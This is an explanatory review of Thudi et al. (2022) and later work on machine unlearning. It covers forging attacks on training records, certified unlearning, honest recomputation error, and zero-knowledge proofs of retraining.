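# Thudi et al. (2022) on why machine unlearning needs auditable algorithmic definitions

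## What unlearning is and what the paper claims

Machine unlearning means changing or replacing a trained model so that chosen training data no longer influence it. The subject grew out of privacy law, and much of the research looks for methods that take less computation than retraining the whole model. Anvith Thudi, Hengrui Jia, Ilia Shumailov and Nicolas Papernot, of the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, presented *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2022. They asked how anyone outside a company could tell that unlearning had taken place. They concluded that nobody can tell from the finished model or from a record of its training, and that the owner can make a checkable claim only about the procedure that produced the model.

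The legal background to unlearning is the right to erasure, or right to be forgotten, in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It requires an organisation to delete a person's data without undue delay in several situations, such as when the person withdraws consent and there is no other legal basis for processing the data. Removing data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) wrote in an opinion for national regulators. According to that opinion, a regulator that finds unlawful processing may order the model's owner to erase part of the training data or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself.

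In the consultation version of its guidance, *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), France's data protection authority, the CNIL, said that developers who still hold the training data should consider retraining unless the burden is disproportionate. They may save up requests and retrain periodically. How far a person can insist on retraining is disputed. In *Models in the dark*, a survey of the legal and technical literature, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) quote Juliussen and colleagues as saying that Article 17 supports a demand for full retraining. They also quote the CNIL as saying that an owner may in principle refuse because of the high cost of retraining.

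### How an example leaves its mark

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by means of a long list of numbers, its weights. Training usually starts from random weights and corrects them in small steps. At each step the training program draws a minibatch, a small group of training examples, and uses a loss function to measure how wrong the model is on each of them. The gradient of the loss shows how the error would change if each weight moved a little. The program averages the gradients over the minibatch and shifts the weights in the direction that reduces the error:

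wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η · (1/b) · [∇L(wₜ, x₁) + … + ∇L(wₜ, x_b)]

Here wₜ stands for the weights before the step, η for the learning rate (the size of the correction), b for the number of examples in the minibatch and ∇L(wₜ, x) for the gradient on example x. If a model has a single weight of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 and two examples with gradients of 2 and 4, the average gradient is 3 and the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.2. Two examples with gradients of 1 and 5 would also give 0.2, so no one can tell from the new weight alone which pair the program used. Much of the paper's argument is based on this loss of information in the average.

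Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so one example's effect carries into all later steps. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give this as one reason an owner cannot simply remove an example from a trained model. They also knew of no way to measure what a single example had contributed to a deep network's weights, and they note that random sampling and parallel hardware can produce different weights from the same data.

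### Exact and approximate unlearning

In exact unlearning, the owner retrains all or part of the model from scratch without the data to be forgotten. This avoids having to work out what those data contributed to the model, but retraining takes a lot of compute.

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for retraining with a scheme called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The model owner divides the data into shards that do not overlap, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, in the simplest version by majority vote. With ten equal shards, deleting one example means retraining only one of the ten models. Slicing reduces the retraining further. Each model trains on its shard in portions, or slices, and the owner saves a checkpoint of the model's weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then restart from the last checkpoint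 saved before the model trained on the deleted example.

In their tests, Bourtoule and colleagues used 20 shards of 50 slices each. Compared with full retraining, the scheme was 4.63 times faster for 8 deletion requests on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on both. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, the scheme was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and top-5 accuracy (how often the right label is among the model's five best guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already trained on other data recovered most of that loss. Small shards produce weak models, and sharding stops saving time once the requests outnumber the shards by about three to one. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) adds that the basic scheme's guarantee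 of exact unlearning holds on the condition that people's deletion requests do not depend on the models the owner has already published.

Approximate unlearning edits the existing model's weights to resemble those that retraining would have given. Amnesiac machine learning, for instance, stores the weight changes that came from each piece of data and subtracts the relevant ones on request. In the one-weight example above, the owner would add 0.3 back. This takes very little computation, but the program computed all the later training steps from weights that the deleted data had already shifted, and those steps stay in the model.

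Developers of such methods have therefore tried to show that unlearning worked by examining the resulting model. Some measure how far the edited weights are from retrained ones. Others run membership inference attacks, which try to guess from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data, and treat a failed attack as a sign of forgetting. In *Effective implementation of data subjects’ rights*, an expert report commissioned by the EDPB, Shrishak (2025) considers the attacks unreliable for this purpose because a well-made model resists them whether or not its owner has removed anything.

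Bourtoule and colleagues, including Jia and Papernot, noted in 2019 that two models trained on different data can have the same weights. They offered the training algorithm itself as evidence of unlearning, assuming it was implemented correctly. They also assumed that the service provider was honest. The 2022 paper drops that assumption and treats the model owner as an adversary who wants to keep the old model while convincing a verifier that the data are gone.

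### From proof of learning to "proof of unlearning"

If the procedure is what matters, an owner might simply document it. A technique for doing so existed. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, a paper that Thudi and Papernot co-wrote, had devised it for disputes over who trained a model, and for checking work that an owner farms out to other people's computers. During training the owner keeps a training record (the authors' "log") with regular checkpoints, the examples in each minibatch, a cryptographic signature of those examples and settings such as the learning rate. A verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training from there with the listed examples and compares the outcome with the next checkpoint in the record. The two rarely match to the last digit, because hardware and software introduce small numerical differences. So the verifier accepts any gap up to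 a tolerance ε. For a record that lists every step, the test is

d(wₜ₊₁, g(wₜ, xₜ)) ≤ ε

where g is the training step, xₜ the recorded minibatch and d a measure of distance between two sets of weights. Repeating everything would cost as much as the original training, and Jia and colleagues have the verifier recompute only the largest weight changes in each epoch, an epoch being one full pass through the data.

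They designed the test against a thief who knows the final weights, the training data and the settings, but not the intermediate checkpoints or the random choices behind them. They argued that inventing a complete record from that position takes at least as much work as honest training. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) disputed the scheme's security. Thudi and colleagues raise a separate objection, which would stand even if the scheme stopped every thief.

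Thudi et al. adapt the scheme into a "proof of unlearning", which they present as a strawman whose failure is meant to be instructive. After a deletion request, the owner retrains without the data and submits the record of the new run. The verifier recomputes the steps, confirms that none of the minibatches contain the deleted data, and accepts the proof.

In a deletion case, the model's owner is the one with a motive to cheat. The owner would rather not pay for retraining and already has the true record of the original run, so there is no need to invent a training history. The owner can keep every checkpoint, find the steps whose minibatches contained the deleted example and, for those steps, list other examples that would have moved the weights by nearly the same amount. If a dataset has 60,000 examples and each minibatch holds 1,000, ten epochs take 600 steps, and a given example appears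 in ten of them. The owner alters those ten entries and submits the other 590 unchanged. Thudi and colleagues call this kind of substitution forging. They prove that it is possible under certain conditions, and they carried it out on single training steps of a small image classifier.

They note that locking the original record against changes would not stop this, because the owner claims to have retrained the model and is entitled to submit a new record. A verifier who had kept the old weights could refuse a "retrained" model identical to the old one. That would be sensible, but the proof of unlearning as described has no such rule about retraining.

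Thudi et al. (2022) illustrate unlearning with a Lego castle built from bricks borrowed from many friends, with each friend's bricks spread throughout. When one friend wants their bricks back, the builder can take the whole castle apart and rebuild it, which corresponds to retraining. If the builder had kept each friend's bricks to a single wall, only that wall would need rebuilding, as in sharded training. Approximate unlearning is like a special tool for pulling bricks out of the standing castle. If two friends lent identical bricks and one of the second friend's is unused, the builder might return that one and leave the castle alone. Anyone who would allow this must also consider a builder who paints bricks so that any friend's brick can pass for another's and the castle never has to change. The training record corresponds to an album of photographs taken during construction. The builder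 has the real album and only has to retouch a few pictures, while a thief who steals the castle has no album to start from.

### The thesis and its two requirements

The paper's argument has two steps. The first concerns definitions that count a model as unlearned whenever retraining without a person's data could have produced its weights. If training with the data can lead to the same weights, the original model already meets such a definition, and Thudi et al. write that "one could unlearn without modifying the model at all". The second step concerns stricter definitions, such as that of Bourtoule and colleagues, which requires the distribution of models produced by unlearning to be identical to the distribution produced by retraining. A single model is one draw from a distribution, so inspecting it cannot establish which distribution it came from. Shrishak relayed this part of the argument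 to European regulators as a reason why the usual tests of an edited model fail to show that the data are gone.

The second step extends the point to the training record. If every training step in the record falls within the tolerance, the listed data could have produced the checkpoints, but this doesn't prove that they did. An owner can therefore pass the test with a forged record instead of actually retraining.

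Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning makes sense only as a property of a procedure. They compare this with differential privacy, which guarantees that the output distribution of a randomised procedure hardly changes when one person's data are added or removed. Researchers there also stopped trying to judge the data in isolation and began to reason about the algorithm that processes them.

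Two independent requirements follow. The procedure must remove the effect of the data, and the owner must provide evidence, open to outside audit, of having carried it out. Sharded retraining meets the first requirement by design, but an owner who merely announces having done it has not met the second. Conversely, an owner might prove that a program subtracted some stored weight changes, but the person who asked for deletion would still not know whether that was enough to remove the data's effect.

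This distinction also softens the paper's harshest claim, that forging "invalidates" approximate unlearning. Forging rules out judging an approximate method by the weights it produces. It does not rule out certified removal methods, which edit the weights but come with a mathematical guarantee about the editing algorithm. Thudi and colleagues say that someone must still verify that the certified algorithm was the one used. The argument also doesn't count against an honest owner who retrains. The new model is free of the data, but the owner has no way to prove this to an outsider.

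Thudi et al. point to verifiable computation as a source of the missing evidence, since it lets an outsider confirm which computation someone performed and on which data. They acknowledge that it would not be enough alone, because an owner could search for substitute examples beforehand and then truthfully prove a computation that used them. An audit would therefore also need some control over where the training data came from. They expect the checking to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a regulator could do it for them. In 2026, however, Grasshoff and colleagues still found no standard mechanism for verifying approximate unlearning.

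## The mathematical argument: the same weights from different data

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its training data are plain numbers. The loss on a number x is ½(w − x)², so the gradient is w − x and each step moves the weight towards the data. With a learning rate of 0.1, the minibatch {2, 4} has an average gradient of −3 and moves w from 0 to 0.3. The minibatch {1, 5} has the same average gradient and also moves w to 0.3, so a record that lists {1, 5} passes the verifier's test even if the program trained on the 4.

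In this model, the two minibatches stay interchangeable throughout training because both have an average gradient of w − 3 at every value of w. With either pair, the weight passes through 0.3, 0.57 and 0.813 on its way to 3. In a neural network, two minibatches with the same average gradient at one checkpoint will usually have different ones at the next, so an owner has to look for new substitutes at each step.

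### Forging maps

Thudi and colleagues call a training record valid if every step passes the verifier's test at the chosen tolerance. In their sense, a model could have come from a dataset exactly when a valid record connects the two. They let the program draw the data in any order.

A forging map turns records made with one dataset, D, into records on another, D′. It keeps all the checkpoints and changes only the listed minibatches, and each altered step must still pass at tolerance ε. If such a map exists for every exact record on D (one with no error), then D′ forges D. If maps exist in both directions, the two datasets are forgeable. In a deletion case, D′ would be D without the person's data. With a tolerance of 0.01, the owner of the one-weight model could replace {2, 4} with {1, 5.1}, which would have moved the weight to 0.305.

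Forging is easy when the two datasets are almost the same. In the one-weight model, changing every number in a minibatch by 0.1 changes the new weight by at most 0.01, so at a tolerance of 0.01, any dataset works if each of its numbers is within 0.1 of the original. Forging would also be easy with a D′ so varied that, for any update the owner might need, some minibatch in it produces nearly the same update. Thudi and colleagues suggest calling such a dataset a "universal" forger, though they expect it to be hard to construct.

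Theorem 1 in Thudi et al. (2022) states that two datasets are forgeable with no error (ε = 0) if and only if training on them can produce exactly the same sequences of weights. One direction follows from the definition, since a forging map doesn't change the weights, so every sequence from D can also come from D′. For the other direction, if every sequence from D can also come from D′, one can pair each record on D with a record on D′ that has the same checkpoints, and that pairing is a forging map. The theorem nearly restates the definition, and Thudi et al. concede that it adds little to their argument about unlearning.

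### The probability bound

Exact agreement is unrealistic for a real network, so Theorem 2 allows a tolerance and gives a lower bound on the probability that D′ forges D. It assumes that all the examples in both datasets are drawn independently from the same source and that each training step averages over a minibatch. Averages over large minibatches tend to be close together, so one minibatch can replace another.

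Suppose the weights are fixed. The update from one random example has a mean μ and a variance σ², where σ² is the sum of the variances of all the individual weights. Averaging over b examples leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by b. Markov's inequality states that a quantity that is never negative reaches a level a with probability at most its mean divided by a. Applied to the squared distance between a minibatch's update and μ, it becomes a many-dimensional form of Chebyshev's inequality:

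P(distance from μ ≥ r) ≤ σ² / (b·r²)

Call the right-hand side q. The recorded minibatch lands within r of μ with probability at least 1 − q. If D′ has n minibatches, at least one of them lands within r of μ with probability at least 1 − qⁿ. When both happen, the two updates are at most 2r apart, and the substitution passes at a tolerance of ε = 2r. (The paper writes ε for the radius r and 2ε for the tolerance.) For records of at most m steps, and α possible records on D, Thudi and colleagues arrive at a probability of at least

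[(1 − q)(1 − qⁿ)]^(m·α)

where q now uses the largest σ² at any weights that training can reach.

For example, with a single record (α = 1), an update variance of 1, a radius of 0.1 (so a tolerance of 0.2) and 60 minibatches in D′, the term qⁿ is negligible, and the bound depends on the minibatch size as follows.

| Examples per minibatch | Bound for one step | Bound for 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
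| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.00003 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.999 | 0.90 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Sixty minibatches of a million examples require a dataset of 60 million, so the theorem guarantees very little at ordinary dataset sizes. The strength of the guarantee depends on the variance, σ². A small learning rate reduces σ², because the variance is calculated after the update is multiplied by the learning rate. A larger network tends to increase it, because the variance is summed over more weights.

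The full theorem is weaker still, because a forging map must work for every record that training on D could have produced. With 60 minibatches and 100 steps, there are 60¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁷⁸. For the bound to reach even one half, each minibatch would need more than 10¹⁸⁰ examples. A dishonest owner has an easier task, because they need to alter only one real record and can regroup the remaining examples into new minibatches, whereas the theorem takes the minibatches in D′ as given. Forging may therefore be much easier in practice than the bound implies, although *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) reports that existing attacks often leave errors several orders of magnitude above those of honest recomputation.

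The proof also has a gap. Multiplying the probabilities for separate steps assumes that the steps are independent, but they all draw on the same D′, and each starts from weights that earlier data produced. Adding up the chances of failure avoids the multiplication. For 100 steps, this still gives a lower bound of about 0.99 on the probability of success with minibatches of a million, but no useful bound with minibatches of 1,000. Even this doesn't settle what happens after the first epoch, when minibatches repeat and the weights already depend on them.

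### From a limit to a general claim

If the minibatches grow without limit while the number and length of the records stay fixed, the bound in Theorem 2 approaches 1 for any tolerance above zero. Theorem 3 uses this limit to prove that forgeable datasets exist. Suppose an owner can choose the minibatch size and keep collecting examples from the same source, and any particular example has zero probability of being drawn. Then for every tolerance above zero, almost every dataset D is part of some larger finite dataset that a second dataset can forge without sharing any examples with it. The proof only requires the probability to be above zero at some finite size, because an event with positive probability must be possible.

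The paper's main conclusion, Corollary 2, is that unlearning is not well defined for minibatch gradient descent, either over training records or over the final models in those records. A definition has to work for every finite dataset, so a single counterexample defeats it. A verifier has to allow some tolerance for rounding errors, and for any nonzero tolerance, Theorem 3 shows there is a dataset whose training records are equally consistent with the owner never having used any of it.

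Theorem 3 doesn't show that an owner can forge the record in front of the verifier, because it applies to an enlarged dataset, which need not be the one the owner trained on. Thudi and colleagues say in a footnote that "we have not even shown what the examples we know exist look like". Suppose the one-weight model had trained on the minibatch {2, 100}, and every other number in the dataset lay between 0 and 10. The recorded step takes w from 0 to 5.1, while no minibatch without the 100 can take it past 1. No reasonable tolerance covers that gap, so the verifier can tell from the record that the program used something unusual. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) likewise report in *The Measure of Deception* that the data that could imitate a given update make up a vanishingly small part of all possible data.

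### What is possible and what is probable

Even when a forged record exists, it shows only that training could have produced the weights without the deleted data. Training without that data may still be much less likely to produce them. For example, training on the full dataset might end at w = 0.3 nine times in ten, while training without one person's data ends there one time in ten. Both procedures can reach 0.3, so a definition based on reachable weights counts the original model as already unlearned. Yet a verifier who sees 0.3 has fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that the owner used the person's data, whereas Thudi and colleagues find "no information" in records of forgeable datasets.

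Certified unlearning compares these probabilities. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) require that, for every dataset, removed example and set of models, the chance that the removal procedure produces a model in the set is between 1/c and c times the chance that retraining without the example does. The logarithm of c corresponds to the privacy parameter in differential privacy, and it is zero for retraining itself. In the example above, leaving the model alone gives a ratio of 9 for the outcome 0.3 and 1/9 for all other outcomes together. The parameter is therefore at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so doing nothing no longer counts as perfect unlearning.

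*Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proves that differentially private training is enough to meet a guarantee of this type. Its method estimates the weights that retraining would have given, then adds enough noise to hide the error in the estimate. According to *The Unseen Threat* (2026), two common versions of such guarantees assume that training has a single best solution or settles into a single long-run distribution, which may rule out complex models.

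Thudi and colleagues anticipated the objection that unlearning should be judged by the distribution of checkpoints that training produces. They reply that an owner can also choose how often each data sequence comes up. If several sequences from D map to the same forged sequence on D′, the owner gives the forged sequence their combined probability. Training on D′ then produces the same distribution of checkpoints as training on D, up to the tolerance.

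This works mathematically, but the owner has to calculate the new probabilities from records made with the deleted data. A program that samples this way never reads the person's examples but still depends on them. It also isn't what people usually mean by retraining, which draws the remaining examples at random. A definition that names the retraining algorithm, including how it samples, excludes this method, but anyone who adopts such a definition accepts the paper's thesis that unlearning is a property of procedures. The paper's other reply, that someone must still check that the owner ran the certified algorithm, is stronger.

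### Examples that need little unlearning

Some of the same researchers later studied how likely training is to produce a given model with and without a particular example. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a form of differentially private training that shortens any gradient above a set length and adds random noise to each update. The standard privacy guarantee covers the worst possible example in the worst possible dataset. They derived a separate guarantee for each example in a particular dataset by bounding the distance between the distributions of models trained with and without it. They also proved that the guarantee for a full training run can be calculated from the expected privacy loss at each step, where the usual method uses the worst case.

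Their tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Many examples had much better guarantees than the standard analysis gives, some by more than a factor of ten. Examples that the model classified correctly had better guarantees on average than those it got wrong, and most of the improvement came in the later half of training. Thudi and colleagues argue that an example with a strong enough guarantee does not need to be unlearned, because training without it would very probably have led to a similar model.

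The title refers to examples whose gradients resemble those of their neighbours. In the usual version of private training, though, the program adds up the gradients, and an example's guarantee depends on the size of its own gradient. Similarity to other examples matters in the analysis when the program averages the gradients instead. With averaging, larger minibatches improved the guarantee, through the same effect as in Theorem 2. But averaging isn't yet practical, because it would need far more noise to protect the worst case.

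The 2023 paper also proposes a new basis for forgeability. Instead of altering a record, an owner accused of using an example could submit a dataset without it, along with the original checkpoints and the details of the private training. If the example's guarantee is strong, an auditor who has only this material can't tell whether the example was used. The paper questions the older framework because nobody knew how to choose the tolerance or distance measure properly. A practical drawback of the new proposal is that computing one example's guarantee takes several training runs. The paper also describes a simple unlearning algorithm that keeps the model as long as the guarantees allow it and retrains otherwise, but acknowledges that checking the guarantees makes the algorithm no more efficient than retraining.

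Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, used these guarantees to predict how many training steps a deletion takes. The model's owner continues training it, with added noise, on the remaining data. The distance from a retrained model shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, down to a floor that depends on how far the original training was from settling. The number of steps needed therefore grows with the logarithm of the deleted example's privacy loss, a bound on how much that example shifted the distribution of models. Once the loss is large, doubling it adds a roughly fixed number of steps.

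Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues tested the prediction on CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house-number images. They ranked the training examples by privacy loss, estimated from 35 checkpoints of a single run, and formed five sets of 1,000 examples. For each set, they counted the epochs until the model's scores came within 5% of a retrained model's. Sets with higher losses took longer. The pattern also appeared in ordinary training without added noise, which the theory doesn't cover. The scores included accuracy on the deleted data and a membership inference attack, so they measure the model's behavior and can't certify that the deleted data's influence was gone. The theorem also covers only one example at a time. The researchers tried existing bounds for groups, but these were too loose to distinguish sets that clearly needed different amounts of unlearning.

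### Why the training algorithm matters too

The definitions so far tie unlearning to a procedure for removing data. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proved that the original training procedure also matters for a large class of methods. These after-the-fact methods take a trained model, the full dataset and the data to be forgotten, and make no reference to how the model was trained.

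Gunn starts from a loose definition of certified unlearning, which generalises the one in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025). The unlearning method's output must be nearly indistinguishable from that of some reference algorithm that sees only the remaining data, but the reference doesn't have to be ordinary retraining. Suppose a method meets this definition for every possible training algorithm. Gunn picks an example x that is not in the dataset and constructs a contrived training algorithm, which returns a model with all its weights at zero if x is in the data and trains normally otherwise.

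An owner could use this algorithm in two ways. They could train without x, get a normal model and use the method to remove some data. Or they could add x, get a blank model and use the method to remove the same data together with x. The remaining data are identical in both cases, so both outputs must be close to the same reference, and therefore to each other. So the method does about as well starting from a blank model as from the trained one. It makes no real use of the trained model, so it can't do better than retraining.

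Any security proof for a useful after-the-fact method must therefore depend on the training algorithm. Some earlier certified methods have proofs that don't depend on it, but Gunn describes these methods as essentially "re-training in disguise" in the conditions where the proofs apply, and notes that they don't guarantee that the resulting model is accurate. The invented algorithm is artificial, and the result doesn't rule out proofs that cover a broad family of realistic training methods, as long as the family excludes algorithms like it. But an auditor who relies on such a proof needs evidence both that the original training belonged to the family and that the owner carried out the deletion.

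## Experiments: detecting false training records and proving what was run

Thudi and colleagues tested forging on LeNet-5, a small image classifier with about 60,000 weights, which they trained on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. They picked an image at random, took a training step that had used it, and drew random minibatches from the rest of the data. They kept the minibatch whose update came closest to the recorded one. The forging error is the distance between the recorded checkpoint and the one that minibatch produced.

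With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶ across 100 trials, each with a different image and checkpoint, although the paper elsewhere gives 10⁻⁵ for large minibatches. Larger minibatches reduced the error by several orders of magnitude, as the researchers expected from Theorem 2. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew substitutes from a pool of only 1,000 images. They took this to suggest that an owner could claim to have deleted most of the dataset.

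Thudi and colleagues did not forge a whole training record, which would require forging a step successfully in every epoch, and they tested only one small network. The owner also has to compute a full training step for every candidate minibatch. MNIST has 60 steps per epoch at this minibatch size, so trying more than 60 candidates per forged step would take more computation than retraining.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with the reproduction error that an honest owner's record would show, so it's hard to say whether 10⁻⁶ is small. The learning rate of 0.01 multiplies every update, so a gap of 10⁻⁶ between weights means a gap of 10⁻⁴ between the average gradients.

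### How much error is honest

Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023), in *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, argue that a verifier should accept no error. A computer that repeats the same operations in the same order gets the same result to the last digit, so a verifier with the original random seeds, software and hardware should be able to reproduce every checkpoint exactly, and any difference points to cheating. For models and datasets from earlier forging experiments, they also proved that existing methods could not have found a substitute with exactly the same gradient at the checkpoints they tested.

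Suliman and colleagues, in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, accept this for high-stakes cases where the original hardware is available, but consider it unrealistic as a general rule. Training software usually runs quick speed tests to pick the fastest routine for each operation on the GPU, the chip that does the computation. The routine it picks can vary between runs, and so can the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The order affects the result because computers round after each addition. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

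To measure the effect, Suliman and colleagues trained four models, recomputed their checkpoints ten times and recorded the largest errors. The models were a small network for census data, LeNet on MNIST, a transformer for film reviews and a larger image classifier with 5.7 million weights. At full precision on the original GPU, no error was larger than about 10⁻⁶. Minibatch size changed the error by at most a factor of ten, and larger models did not have consistently larger errors. For LeNet, they also compared two GPUs, an RTX 4090 and a Tesla V100.

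| How LeNet's steps were recomputed | Largest honest error |
|---|---|
| Same GPU, speed tests on | about 10⁻⁸ |
| Different GPU, speed tests on | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Same GPU, speed tests off | 0 |
| Different GPU, speed tests off | about 10⁻⁶ |
| Low-precision training (bfloat16) | about 7 × 10⁻⁵ |

They then forged steps in the same records. Replacing a whole minibatch gave errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest error, both at full precision and in float16, a 16-bit number format. In bfloat16, which keeps fewer digits, the errors were still about 100 times the largest honest error. For LeNet at full precision, the forging error was therefore at least 10⁻⁴, a hundred times what Thudi and colleagues reported for the same kind of network with the same dataset and learning rate. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the original figure may make forging look easier than it is.

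Replacing one example is easier, because the rest of the minibatch stays the same and dominates the average. The forging error ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error, except in bfloat16, where it sometimes fell to the level of honest error. Forging was easier when the model already had a low loss on the example being replaced, because its gradient was then small and another example with a small gradient could take its place. This fits the finding in *Gradients Look Alike* that correctly classified examples had better privacy guarantees on average. But most gradients are large early in training, and the owner has to forge those steps too.

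One badly forged step is enough to expose a false training record if the verifier checks that step, but the spot checks in proof of learning could miss it. Suliman and colleagues note that proving what data a model was trained on requires recomputing every step, which may be impossible for large transformers trained on web-scale data.

### Choosing the tolerance

Suppose a verifier with an RTX 4090 measures an error of 10⁻⁸ for honest LeNet training and sets the tolerance there. An honest owner who trained on a V100 could be off by as much as 10⁻⁶ and fail the test. Raising the tolerance to 10⁻⁶ would let that owner pass, but it might also let through a forged step with the error that Thudi and colleagues reported.

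Suliman and colleagues conclude that the forging methods known so far don't fool a verifier who has carefully measured honest error for the setup in question. Thudi and colleagues had not specified how much error a verifier should tolerate, saying that it probably varies from case to case. They accepted that a verifier might be content with a test that stops every known attack, but expected an arms race between forging and verification.

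A regulator who sets rules before training begins could avoid much of this problem. If owners had to switch off the speed tests and record their hardware and software, a verifier with the same setup could demand zero error, as Baluta and colleagues propose. This would not help with models already trained under other conditions.

### Substitutes with no error

Zero tolerance rules out approximate substitutes, but not different data with exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues studied when such data exist for fully connected networks, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. They proved that two different examples can't have the same gradient when each minibatch contains one example and the class labels are ordinary.

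With larger minibatches, exact substitutes can exist. Let d be the number of input values per example, b the minibatch size and h the number of units in the first hidden layer. Changing the inputs gives d·b numbers to choose. The gradient stays the same if the changes have no effect on the first layer's outputs, which takes h·b equations, and cancel out in the gradient of its weights, which takes h·d more. If there are more unknowns than equations, there are infinitely many solutions:

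d·b > h·(d + b)

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. For 32 images and 8 hidden units, the left side of the condition is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact substitutes exist. With 100 hidden units, the right side rises to 81,600 and the condition fails. Meeting it would then take at least 115 images, and no minibatch is large enough once the hidden layer has as many units as the image has pixels. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so substitutes may still exist when it fails.

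The solutions also may not be valid images, because the equations allow any value while a pixel must be a whole number from 0 to 255. A verifier can reject data outside the valid range. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid substitutes and conjecture that the search may be computationally infeasible. Dixit and colleagues add that, under mild conditions, the volume of data that can imitate an update shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where ε is the error allowed in the gradient and r is a number below d that depends on the model.

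### Proving the procedure

A training record can't prove which data the owner used, so Thudi and colleagues called for verifiable computation and checks on where the data came from. They also considered simpler rules, such as allowing an owner to train only once, which might prevent a forged "new" run but would be hard to enforce. They couldn't specify which checks on the data would be enough, because they didn't know what forgeable datasets look like.

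Two of them, Thudi and Papernot, have since helped develop a proof of this kind for simple models. Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, mainly address differential privacy. They first prove that an auditor who can only query a model or a training service may be unable to detect that it violates its privacy guarantee. Their alternative is for the owner and the verifier to interact, using commitments, which fix a value without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct and reveal nothing else. For unlearning, the procedure has four steps:

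1. Before any deletion request arrives, the owner commits to every training example.
2. After a request, the owner adjusts the weights to fit the remaining data, starting from the old model if they like, and commits to the result.
3. The owner proves in zero knowledge that the average gradient on the remaining data is no longer than a set limit, Δ.
4. The owner and the verifier together generate random noise that neither can steer, and add it to the committed weights.

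The method requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve upwards at a rate of at least λ. A gradient no longer than Δ then means that the weights are within Δ/λ of the lowest point. Retraining to the same standard would also end within Δ/λ of it, so the two sets of weights are at most 2Δ/λ apart, and the noise can hide that difference. Its standard deviation is

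σ = 2Δ·√ln(1/δ) / (λ·p)

where p is the privacy parameter and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The one-weight model from the previous section has λ = 1. If its data are 1, 2 and 6, the best weight is their average, 3. Once the owner deletes the 6, the best weight is 1.5. At the old weight, the gradient on the remaining data is 1.5, so the weight fails the test if Δ is 0.01. To pass, the owner has to move the weight to between 1.49 and 1.51. With p = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.07.

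Forging a training history doesn't help the owner here, because the verifier doesn't check how the owner reached the weights. The remaining data almost determine what the weights must be. The proof still concerns a procedure, since the final weights alone wouldn't show that the noise was random.

Neural networks don't have this bowl shape, so their gradient can be small at many points, including points that training reached using the deleted data. If a network fits all its training examples closely, its gradient on the examples left after deletion may be almost zero, and the old model could pass the test unchanged. Bell and colleagues therefore limit the method to convex models, though an owner could use it on the last layer of a neural network.

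Their timings are for proving differential privacy, not unlearning. For logistic regression on data the size of MNIST, verification took about 3 hours on a laptop, compared with roughly 100 hours for an earlier method. The new method checks one gradient for each of the 60,000 examples, about a quarter as many as the earlier one, and it also checks far less noise. An unlearning proof would check almost as many gradients, which suggests it would take about as long. Training took less than 20 seconds on a GPU, so verification took hundreds of times longer, even though it involves fewer gradients. The computation required grows in proportion to the size of the dataset, and Bell and colleagues think the method is probably impractical for very large ones. The proofs from their test program convince only the verifier who takes part, although the design allows for proofs that anyone can check.

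### Proofs for retraining and for language models

In *zkUnlearner*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a proof of retraining that covers any model trained by gradient descent, including neural networks. The model's owner commits to the dataset once, along with a list of ones and zeros that marks which examples to keep. The proof multiplies each example's contribution by its mark, so a deleted example contributes nothing. The owner can't add new data because the committed dataset never changes, and each new list keeps the earlier zeros so that deleted data stay excluded.

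Proving that the computation was run isn't enough if the owner can choose the minibatches. Wang and colleagues therefore select them with a verifiable random function, which produces random numbers and a proof that the owner didn't tamper with them. This prevents the owner from using substitute minibatches picked in advance, the weakness of verifiable computation that Thudi and colleagues had pointed out.

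Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of the deleted example. Wang and colleagues add a proof that compares each selected example's update with the deleted example's update and flags close matches. Someone must then decide what to do with the matches, since they may belong to other people who have not asked for deletion.

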